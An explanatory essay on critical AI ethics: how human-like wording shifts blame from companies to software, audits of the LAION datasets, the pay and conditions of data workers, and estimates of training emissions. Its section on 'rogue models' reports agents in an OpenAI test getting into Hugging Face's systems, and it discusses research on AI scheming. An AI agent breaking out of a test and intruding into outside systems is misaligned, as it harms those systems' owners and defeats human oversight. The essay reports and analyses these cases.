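| Type of wording | Human-like version | Version with the company or user as subject |
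|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The app knows which customers will leave | The phone company scores its customers using records of past cancellations |
| Acting | The algorithm rejected your claim | The insurer set its software to reject claims like yours |
| Biology | The network's neurons recognise tumours | The developer fitted a formula to scans that doctors had labelled |
| Communicating | The assistant told her to stop her medication | The company sold her a chatbot that produced advice to stop her medication |

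Most sentences of this kind are harmless, and people have long said that a printer "refuses" to work. The wording matters more after an accident, such as a self-driving car crash, an example Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give in their research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Blaming the car's poor judgement leaves out the developers, the company and the operator. Freire and colleagues also warn that changing "learned" to "was trained" is not enough, because the passive verb can hide the developers too.

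### The case against the word "AI"

Bender thinks the term "artificial intelligence" causes the same trouble on a larger scale, because it names no coherent set of technologies but sounds like a single thing that could act. Bender argues that definitions of it usually rely on human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined, or on a vague similarity to people. Depending on the definition, a system might count as AI if it does something that only people used to do, or only if it can do everything people can.

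Narayanan and Kapoor still use the term "AI", but they show why it confuses debate by imagining a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for any kind of transport. According to The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, people in that world would mix up bicycles with spacecraft when arguing about safety, cost or pollution, and fraud would be easy.

The word "general" has a similar problem, and Bender separates three meanings. Researchers may mean that a system works on new examples of the task it was trained for, that they can train the same type of algorithm for many different tasks, or that a program learns as flexibly as a person does. A company can have good evidence for one of the first two and let its audience assume the third. The distinction is still useful now that a single model can do many kinds of work, because doing many tasks after very long training is different from learning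 a new one as flexibly as a person does.

Bender also points out that people have always compared the mind to the machines of their day. Descartes compared the nerves to hydraulic machinery, and later writers used pianos and telephone wiring. She concludes that the computer is one more metaphor, which nobody has to use. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, since some comparisons to machines are accurate, such as comparing the heart to a pump.

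Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* also describes who gains from the confusion. Part of its argument is psychological and repeats the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" about fluent text. Joseph Weizenbaum had seen the problem in 1966, when people treated his chatbot ELIZA as if it understood them. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum made it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing about the world. According to Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone's Buying It*, computer scientists nevertheless celebrated ELIZA as proof that machines could replace human labour, and a shocked Weizenbaum spent the rest of his life criticising AI.

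The argument is also economic. *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, in In These Times, summarises it as saying that hype frightens workers into compliance, leads employers to expect lower costs and steers investors' money to any company that can attach "AI" to its name. Bender and Hanna criticise both "boosters", who promise wonders, and "doomers", who they say feed the hype by exaggerating the technology's power. They propose naming the task that somebody wants to automate instead of saying "AI".

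The book's point about workers doesn't depend on its picture of chatbots as elaborate autocomplete, which is out of date (the book went to press in late 2024, according to a review in the design magazine Eye). An employer can threaten people with replacement whether or not the software could do their jobs, and the threat is more frightening if it could.

### "Superintelligence" and "rogue models"

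*Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), a column published in MIT Technology Review on 22 September 2026, applies this criticism to several months of news. It begins in April, when Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. Next, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and then Anthropic (proudly, in Gebru and Bender's view) and Meta (reluctantly) disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced mathematical breakthroughs. Finally, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the two companies were heading straight for a self-improving superintelligence.

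Gebru and Bender complain that journalists covered all of this breathlessly and often repeated the companies' descriptions of software as if it were human. They think companies chose that wording to make software look like an early form of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can. They also dispute that the mathematics was new, and write that specialists who examined the hacking incidents found ordinary security failures.

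Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish translation of the column, summarises its main argument that companies transfer agency from themselves to their products when they call software a "superintelligence" or a "rogue model". This wording markets the products as superhuman and lets the companies avoid answering for their own actions. Gebru and Bender urge policymakers to listen to independent experts and not let companies rush them. Houser (2026) made a similar case the following week in *The Other AIs*, mocking reports that a "civilization" of "rogue agents" had broken out.

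This argument is partly right, since "A rogue model hacked Hugging Face" leaves out OpenAI. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" puts the company back but suggests that an employee planned the attack. A more accurate version is "OpenAI ran agents in a test from which they could reach the internet, and the agents got into Hugging Face's systems." OpenAI is responsible for how it ran the test. The agents should still be the subject of the second clause, because weak security explains how they got out but not why they looked for a way into Hugging Face's systems. An ordinary program on the same badly protected network would not have attacked anyone. The incident is therefore evidence both of carelessness at OpenAI and of what its product can do, and Gebru and Bender give too little weight to the latter.

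AI ethics researchers also treat companies' use of the word "rogue" as a strategy. It may be one, but engineers also use the word as shorthand, and only internal messages or drafts of the announcements would show why a company chose it. The word's effect on readers doesn't depend on the motive, and researchers can measure it.

### Whether human-like wording raises trust

In the most direct test, Inie and colleagues wrote short advertisements for eight pairs of imaginary products, such as two legal advice services or two drones. Each advertisement had a human-like version and a plain one. Each of the 954 participants saw one product from every pair in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, assigned at random. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for themselves, and which they thought would work better for its users.

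People picked the product with human-like wording 51 percent of the time on both questions, which is too close to half to show that the wording increased trust. With nearly 5,000 choices on each question, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the study is good evidence against a large average effect.

Some products did show an effect. In the first of two rounds, people preferred the human-like wording for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and the plain wording for drones. The researchers then swapped the types of wording between products, and people still preferred a human-like description for personal assistants. This suggests that the kind of product matters more than the kind of verb. But the researchers made 32 comparisons across the eight pairs, and only five were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Participants also judged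 fictional products from descriptions of fewer than 80 words, and years of news coverage could affect people differently.

The other experiments that Freire and colleagues review have mixed results. Araujo found that a chatbot with a human name and an informal style seemed more human, but the experiment couldn't show which feature was responsible. Cohn and colleagues changed "the system" to "I" and found that the software didn't seem more human overall. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused the behaviour, but if they did, a claim that a chatbot "knows" medicine would deserve more scrutiny than a claim that it "cares".

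### Whom people blame

Gebru and Bender's column is mainly about blame, which is a separate question from trust. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) found that readers divided responsibility between an AI and its makers differently depending on whether the text presented the AI as an agent or as an instrument. Petersen's own work suggests that such language mainly misleads readers who know little about the technology.

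In other experiments, people were fairly reluctant to blame software. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that participants generally blamed AI agents as much as they blamed people or corporations. The one exception was that participants blamed an AI less when it caused harm than when it avoided harm only by luck. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people do this to avoid a responsibility gap, in which someone has been harmed and nobody can answer for it. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023) reports a similar result from a study of driving assistants. People gave the assistant more credit for avoiding an accident than blame for having one, while insisting that it was only a tool. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants gave the human user an average blame rating of 94 and the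 AI a rating of 25.

So people don't simply blame the machine, at least when the story includes a person they can blame instead. But when they blame a driver or user, the company that made the software escapes responsibility just as it would if they blamed the machine.

### Mental language in research on scheming

Researchers, like companies, write about software as if it had a mind. They include those who study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming in their 2025 paper "Lessons from a Chimp".

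They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made.

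Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, where they say researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely on striking anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. A transcript in which a model appears to lie doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the model would produce the same text if it had nothing to gain. To find that out, researchers need many runs and a comparison condition.

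This criticism concerns methods and leaves open whether AI systems scheme. Researchers who study language models can also repeat a test thousands of times with one word changed, which Terrace could not do. The intrusions of 2026 affected real companies, so nobody can dismiss them as stories about a laboratory animal, but what the agents were "trying" to do is still a matter of interpretation.

### When "goal" is a useful word

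Some mental words, such as "wants" and "goal", help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the most effective way to predict it. A chess player who assumes that the computer wants to win will foresee many of its moves, which nobody could do by following its calculations. Someone who describes an AI agent as having the goal of passing a test will expect it to try another route if the first one is blocked. The sentence "The company built an agent" is true but doesn't lead to that prediction.

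This defence works only if the predictions could turn out to be wrong. If researchers can find a goal to fit anything a model does, attributing goals to the model explains nothing, which is close to Summerfield's complaint about weak theory.

Calling software an agent doesn't have to excuse anyone. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) separates agency from responsibility, noting that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is plainly an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, criticized the historian Yuval Harari for claiming that AI is "not a tool, it is an agent". The employment example suggests that the choice between "tool" and "agent" matters less than either of them supposes. Freire and colleagues propose "agentic tool", a clumsy but accurate term for software that acts with some independence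 on goals set by people.

### What courts do with the wording

Courts have ruled on whether a company can pass responsibility to its software. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered the airline to pay. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites that case and a 2026 German ruling that makes chatbot operators liable for their chatbots' false statements.

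Luccioni and LaCroix describe a growing number of lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of negligence and wrongful death. The plaintiffs allege that the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT to converse has encouraged severe delusions and led to psychosis, suicide and homicide. The suits rely on existing law, and Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the same legal principles ordinarily apply to any commercial product that causes a death.

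People say that ChatGPT encouraged someone's delusion, but this human-like wording has not stopped the plaintiffs from tracing the harm to the chatbot's design and suing OpenAI. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru similarly argued for holding AI companies liable under existing laws. The plaintiffs' claims are still allegations, though, and most people harmed by software never reach a court. Wording could also matter before any lawsuit, when legislators decide whether "autonomous" systems need special rules that would replace ordinary liability.

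### Protest against "AI" as one thing

Luccioni and LaCroix agree with Bender about the term and apply the same criticism to the industry's opponents. Their November 2026 paper describes protesters' placards that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use as if they were all one enemy. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protest against "AI" in general treats it as a single being with its own tendencies, which is also how companies like to present it. Protesters then help advertise the product's power and draw attention away from the people who decided what to build.

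They compare this with a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm that far exceeds the actual harm and is directed at a convenient target. Unusually, the industry's own leaders raise much of the alarm in this case, and Luccioni and LaCroix regard extinction warnings as partly marketing.

The vagueness of the term "AI" can also help a company defend its environmental impact. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive models, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres.

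They advise naming the technology and the company, enforcing existing laws, and writing new ones for particular uses, such as Colorado's law on AI in hiring. This is sensible, but they go too far when they claim that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail. Traffic law covers "vehicles" and still has separate rules for bicycles and lorries. They also offer no evidence that protest slogans make AI companies look more powerful to investors or the public. People who oppose a data centre in their town usually know which building they mean and who wants to put it there, even if their slogans don't say so.

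## Where the training data and the human labour come from

Critical AI ethics researchers audit the contents of the text and image collections that companies use for training. They also document data work, in which people are paid to label, filter, write or rate the material that goes into an AI system.

### How a dataset audit works

Audits of finished products, such as *Gender Shades*, measure a system's errors. A dataset audit looks at what the developer trained the system on, and it has five steps:

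1. Obtain the data, or take a random sample if the whole collection is too large to process.
2. Define the category precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether an item belongs in it.
3. Classify the items, normally with software, because nobody can read millions of captions.
4. Check some of the results by hand, including items that the software passed.
5. Use those checks to estimate how many items the software wrongly flagged or missed, and report the rate with a margin of error.

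The best-known audits of this kind examine datasets from LAION, a German non-profit. LAION publishes lists of links to images on the public web, along with the caption each website gave the image. Its largest list, LAION-5B, has more than five billion entries, and Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

### Hateful captions in a small and a large dataset

Some developers argue that a bigger dataset makes careful selection unnecessary, because the good entries outweigh the bad ones. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues tested this claim in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) by comparing LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, with the English part of LAION-5B, which has more than two billion.

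They sampled 100,000 entries from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. This gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program called pysentimiento then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. A caption failed if any of its scores was above 0.5, and the researchers calculated:

hate content rate = 100 × (captions that failed) / (captions sampled)

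The rate was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger one. The samples are large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Birhane and colleagues reported that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%" from the smaller dataset to the larger one. This is a cautious figure, because they compared the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one, and the central estimates differ by about 15 percent. The increase was about one extra hateful caption in every 2,200, but a reader who sees only "12 percent" could easily think that 12 percent of the captions were hateful.

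The study does not show that size caused the increase. LAION also loosened its filter for the larger dataset, accepting captions that matched their images less closely. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Either would still be a drawback of how LAION grew the dataset, but a developer could in principle grow one without loosening the filter.

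The classifier is a weaker point because, as with the licence-plate alerts, most of what it flagged could be false alarms. If pysentimiento wrongly flagged two harmless captions in every thousand, about two-thirds of the flagged captions in the smaller dataset would be harmless. One caption that scored 0.902 for hate complained that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many people would call ordinary political hostility. The researchers read examples by hand and acknowledged that they knew of no tests of how the program handles different varieties of English. But a constant rate of false alarms could not explain the difference between the datasets, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the rate of flagged captions in either one.

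LAION gave each image a score for how likely it was to be unsafe and recommended a cut-off for filtering. About 6 percent of captions above the cut-off were probably hateful, compared with 0.24 percent below it. Filtering by image score therefore helped, but it could not remove violent or degrading text attached to an inoffensive picture. Developers could remove more of this text by checking the captions as well.

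Later researchers had more computing power. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled all of the smaller dataset instead of a sample, examined images as well as text, and tested whether the dataset's biases passed to models.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Random sampling is a poor way to find something extremely rare. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. Even one such image is illegal and harms the child again. A random sample of 12.8 million entries would have contained about two of the images that the investigation eventually confirmed.

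Thiel therefore searched for known images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from abuse images they have already identified. Software can compute a new image's hash and check it against these lists, so a researcher never has to view the image. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to the known ones, and outside parties verified the new cases this turned up (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the matches to the authorities that handle such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

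404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 images of suspected child sexual abuse, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION immediately took its datasets offline. It pointed out that it distributes links, not images, and that it had filtered for illegal content before release. But messages on LAION's chat server showed that its leaders had known since 2021 that such material might get through.

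In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset. LAION (2024) had compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed at least 65 million other entries that its filters marked as suspicious. These extra removals make it harder to find the illegal links by comparing the old and new lists, because the illegal links are mixed in with millions of harmless ones.

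LAION overstates its case when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of links to abuse images. The figure is an upper bound only on images that were already on somebody's list, because hashes cannot find abuse that nobody has reported. LAION's complaint that it learned of the study from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication is stronger. Security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it can fix the problem before criminals learn about it.

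Cleaning the list did not change the models that companies had already trained on it. Nobody knows how much these images affected those models. Thiel's report suggests the images probably had some influence, but notes that a model could also combine what it had learned separately about children and about sex.

### When outsiders cannot see the data

These audits were possible because LAION published its data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish theirs, and neither do most companies that release downloadable models, so auditors cannot examine their data. Birhane and colleagues complain that Google's papers on several image models left out where the training images came from and what they showed.

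Secrecy also makes comparisons between datasets unfair. LAION had to withdraw its main dataset because outsiders could inspect it, while a company with a worse dataset could avoid criticism by keeping it private. The audits therefore cannot show whether LAION's data was better or worse than anyone else's. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary does not let outsiders sample the data itself.

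Lawsuits sometimes reveal where training data came from. When a group of authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, the case showed that the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a California judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and The Rio Times reported that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The outcome gives companies a strong reason to buy books legally, but no reason to ask authors for permission to train on them.

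### Computer vision papers and surveillance

Researchers can also audit published papers to find out what a field's work is for. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them (Scimex, *Big Brother IS watching you!*).

The researchers closely read a random sample of 100 papers and patents and found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans. According to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, 68 percent concerned bodies or body parts, and 1 percent were described as targeting only non-humans. The researchers then used software to search all the documents for words associated with surveillance, and found that the number of papers that led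 to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. They also found that papers often called people "objects", which can hide what a method is for.

By contrast, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* that surveillance made up only about 5 to 8 percent of computer vision research between 2015 and 2019.

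The two results conflict much less than they seem to, because CSET counted papers on particular tasks, such as face recognition and crowd counting, while Kalluri's team counted any extraction of data about people. A program that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian extracts data about a person, but few people would call that spying, so Scimex's statement that most computer vision research is for spying on people goes beyond the evidence. But CSET's narrow count leaves out general methods that other people later build into surveillance products, and Kalluri's team looked at patents to find these. The fivefold rise is harder to interpret because the conference grew enormously over those decades.

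### What data workers do

Raw data is only part of what a current model needs. People work on it at several stages:

| Stage | What the worker does | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Marks what appears in a picture, video or text | Trains software to recognise the same things |
| Filtering | Classifies violent, sexual or hateful material | Trains software that removes such material from training data and answers |
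| Writing examples | Writes a good answer, or demonstrates a task | Trains the model to imitate it |
| Rating answers | Picks the better of two answers | Trains the model towards the answers people prefer |
| Expert tasks | Sets difficult problems in law, medicine or programming and explains how to mark them | Trains and tests the model on professional work |

The tasks data workers do keep changing. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films herself doing housework so that developers can train robots on the recordings.

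Some workers also stand in for the software. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labelled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day in Kenya. He then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with lonely people as the human behind AI chatbots, switching between personas as an algorithm instructed. He told Koebler that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that the work damaged his marriage.

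### The Kenyan workers who filtered text for OpenAI

The best-documented case began in November 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a program to detect toxic text. It started sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm headquartered in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. Many of the passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project for TIME from interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips.

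About three dozen people did the work. The companies disputed several of the details:

| | Workers and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

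A worker who read 250 passages a shift would have had about two minutes for each one, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. Sama's figure of 70 passages would have allowed nearly eight minutes each.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that the rate also covered its buildings, benefits and managers. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because of the explicit content. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, slightly less than the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, although Perrigo's figures for the workers are after tax.

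OpenAI confirmed that the labels went into a tool that it later built into ChatGPT. It said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty. This may be true, but OpenAI chose the supplier, the price and the text, so it shares the responsibility with Sama.

The project ended in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had begun collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and it blamed a miscommunication. Four workers told Perrigo that managers instead attributed the project's early end to TIME's recent exposé of Sama's moderation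 work for Facebook.

Most of the workers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Ending the harmful contract made the workers safer but left them with less income. A company that cancels such a contract should also replace the income that workers lose.

### Workers who study their own workplaces

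In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that the sociologist Milagros Miceli leads at DAIR, data workers develop their own research questions, whereas journalists and academics usually decide what to ask them. Each worker investigates their question among colleagues and chooses how to present the findings, for example as an essay, podcast, comic or documentary. The method comes from a Marxist tradition in which factory workers documented their own conditions to change them. The project pays participants for all their hours over two to four months. It began with 19 workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany, and now covers nine countries.

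Colleagues may tell a co-worker things that they would not tell a stranger, and someone who has done the job knows what to ask. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Rethinking the inquiry* recounts that the organisers had supplied 20 questions, but one participant thought it pointless to ask about salaries because everybody earned about the same. The organisers learned from this and, in later projects, presented the questions only as a starting point.

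The inquiries are good evidence of what can happen in this industry and how. They can show how an algorithm assigns tasks, how a secrecy clause keeps people from comparing their experiences, or what it takes to start a union. Richard Mathenge, one of the Sama workers on the OpenAI project, documented in *Data Workers Organizing* how conditions at Sama led workers to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023.

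The inquiries cannot show how common these conditions are. The project deliberately recruits people who already belong to unions, works councils or campaign groups, who are probably more dissatisfied, or at least better informed, than the average worker. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effects of data work from those of other badly paid jobs in the same city. A random survey could answer both questions, but companies control the lists of workers researchers would need.

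### Unions, lawsuits and better-paid specialists

Data workers have organised much more since 2023. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, where Asia is now secretary general, is campaigning for higher pay, mental health care and an end to severe non-disclosure agreements. In Germany, workers have set up works councils at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus, and content moderators in Spain have gone on strike. In late November 2026, DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr launched Data Workers United to connect these groups. More than 100 people attended the opening event online, and Dachwitz reports plans for a global congress in autumn 2027. Data Workers United is funded by the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

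The legal cases move slowly. According to CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Perrigo's investigation of Facebook moderation led to a lawsuit in Kenya. Facebook's parent company, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but an appeal court ruled in September 2024 that moderators could sue it there. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on the French outsourcing company Teleperformance, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating employees' fundamental rights. In November, Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* described more than 100 former workers in Kenya who were still seeking accountability.

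Meanwhile, developers need more work from people with expertise the models lack. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI companies, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That is at least 40 times what the Sama workers took home, though the average is Mercor's own figure and many of its contractors live in much more expensive countries.

High pay does not make the work secure. WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Education does not separate well-paid workers from badly paid ones either, since a worker from the United States said at the Data Workers United event that many data workers have degrees.

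### Does AI depend on exploited labour?

Some AI projects depend on exploited labour, but critics often say this of AI in general. That claim is too broad, partly because it combines separate claims about dependence, pay, psychological harm and consent.

Chatbots depend on data work. OpenAI called classifying harmful material "a necessary step". It is hard to estimate how much a 2026 model depends on data work, because developers do not publish how many hours they buy. Developers now use automatic checks and other models for some of the rating, but people still have to write many of the problems and make sure the checks reward the right thing.

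A company can need data work without needing it to be cheap. Thirty-six workers on $240 a month cost about $104,000 a year in basic pay and bonuses. OpenAI could have doubled their pay for another $104,000, and in January 2023 it was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. ChatGPT would still have existed if the workers had earned a decent wage. This weakens the general claim that AI depends on cheap labour, but it strengthens the criticism of OpenAI, because the company can't argue that it had no choice.

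The evidence on pay is strong for the Sama project, because Perrigo had contracts and payslips. Koebler writes that Kenyan data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day, but Mercor's figures show that low pay isn't universal. People also disagree about what makes pay exploitative. The Sama workers wanted to keep the project, so it was probably better than their alternatives, but an employer can take unfair advantage of someone precisely because that person has no better offer.

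Psychological harm depends on the material. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the text had scarred them, and Asia's account is similar. In December 2024 the Guardian reported, citing court filings in the Kenyan Facebook case, that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former moderators. They had volunteered for assessment as part of the lawsuit, so the rate among all moderators could be lower, but this many diagnoses in one workforce is hard to dismiss. This evidence doesn't apply to workers who draw boxes around cars or write chemistry problems.

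Consent is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. To properly agree to read descriptions of child abuse, the workers who accepted these jobs needed to know beforehand what the work involved and be able to refuse it without losing pay. OpenAI believed that Sama's workers could refuse. The published documents do not show whether any did, and secrecy clauses make it hard for other workers to say what they were told.

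The people whose pictures and writing make up the training data usually never agreed to this use. During LAION's clean-up of its dataset, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links but removed every one that matched. The children had no contract they could refuse or employer they could sue, and most probably never knew their pictures were in the dataset.

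## Counting energy, carbon and water

AI companies also need electricity to run their chips, and often water to cool them. Published figures for both can differ a hundredfold. Much of the disagreement is about what to put into one short calculation:

energy (kWh) = number of chips × average power per chip (kW) × hours × overhead

carbon (kg) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity of the electricity (kg per kWh)

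The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. An overhead of 1.10 means cooling and other equipment add 10 percent to the computers' electricity use.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, applied this calculation to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. They assumed 10,000 chips drawing 0.33 kW each for 14.8 days (355 hours), an overhead of 1.10 and a carbon intensity of 0.429 kg per kWh:

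10,000 × 0.33 × 355 × 1.10 ≈ 1.29 million kWh

1.29 million × 0.429 ≈ 550,000 kg, or 550 tonnes

The estimated emissions are about the same as those of a passenger jet making three return flights between San Francisco and New York. The number of chips was a guess based on an Nvidia press release, but it hardly affects the estimate, because half as many chips would have taken twice as long. The carbon intensity of the electricity affects it much more, and the researchers had to use the American average.

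Training BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, took 433,000 kWh. According to *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on Meta's first Llama models, BLOOM's electricity came from a grid that emits 0.057 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, so the training emitted about 25 tonnes. With average American electricity, it would have emitted about 186 tonnes. A manufacturer's power rating can also mislead. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips never drew more than 8.48 kW, although the manufacturer rated it at 10.2 kW.

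### An estimate that was 88 times too high

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published the best-known early figures in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They trained several language models for up to a day each, measured the power used, and multiplied it by the full training times that the developers had reported. They estimated that training the larger version of the Transformer, a translation model, emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of carbon dioxide.

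"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" (2019) estimated the carbon emissions from an architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one. Its estimate for a search that Google had run was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, fuel included.

Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who had written Google's paper on the search, later showed what had gone wrong:

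1. The search took 979 million training steps, and Strubell's team used the right number.
2. They assumed that every step trained the full-size model on eight chips and took 0.00028 hours, which makes 2.19 million chip-hours. At 0.13 kg per chip-hour, that is 284 tonnes.
3. Google had actually searched with a smaller model and fed it an eighth as much text at each step. This needed one chip and 0.00012 hours per step, or about 117,000 chip-hours and 15.2 tonnes. The estimate was therefore 18.7 times too high.
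4. Google's own chips also did 3.3 times as much work per unit of electricity as the chips in the estimate, and its data centre had an overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58. This brings the total down to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate.

Only the factor of 18.7 was a mistake. Strubell's team had estimated the search's emissions in an average American data centre, and Google's was better than average. The researchers who published the correction also admitted that the necessary details were scattered across Google's paper.

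The press made a larger error. Karen Hao's article in MIT Technology Review was headlined "Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars in ..." That figure was for an architecture search, which developers run once to find a design they can reuse in many models. Training the Transformer once emitted about 1/3,000 as much.

The "Stochastic Parrots" paper relied on this literature and repeated the 284-tonne figure in March 2021. Jeff Dean had complained the previous December that the draft ignored research on efficiency, but the correction, which he co-wrote, came out only in April, so Bender and Gebru could not have cited it. They were right that emissions from the largest models would be serious. Training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice the mistaken figure, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models, 40 times the 284 tonnes.

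### Training compared with everyday use

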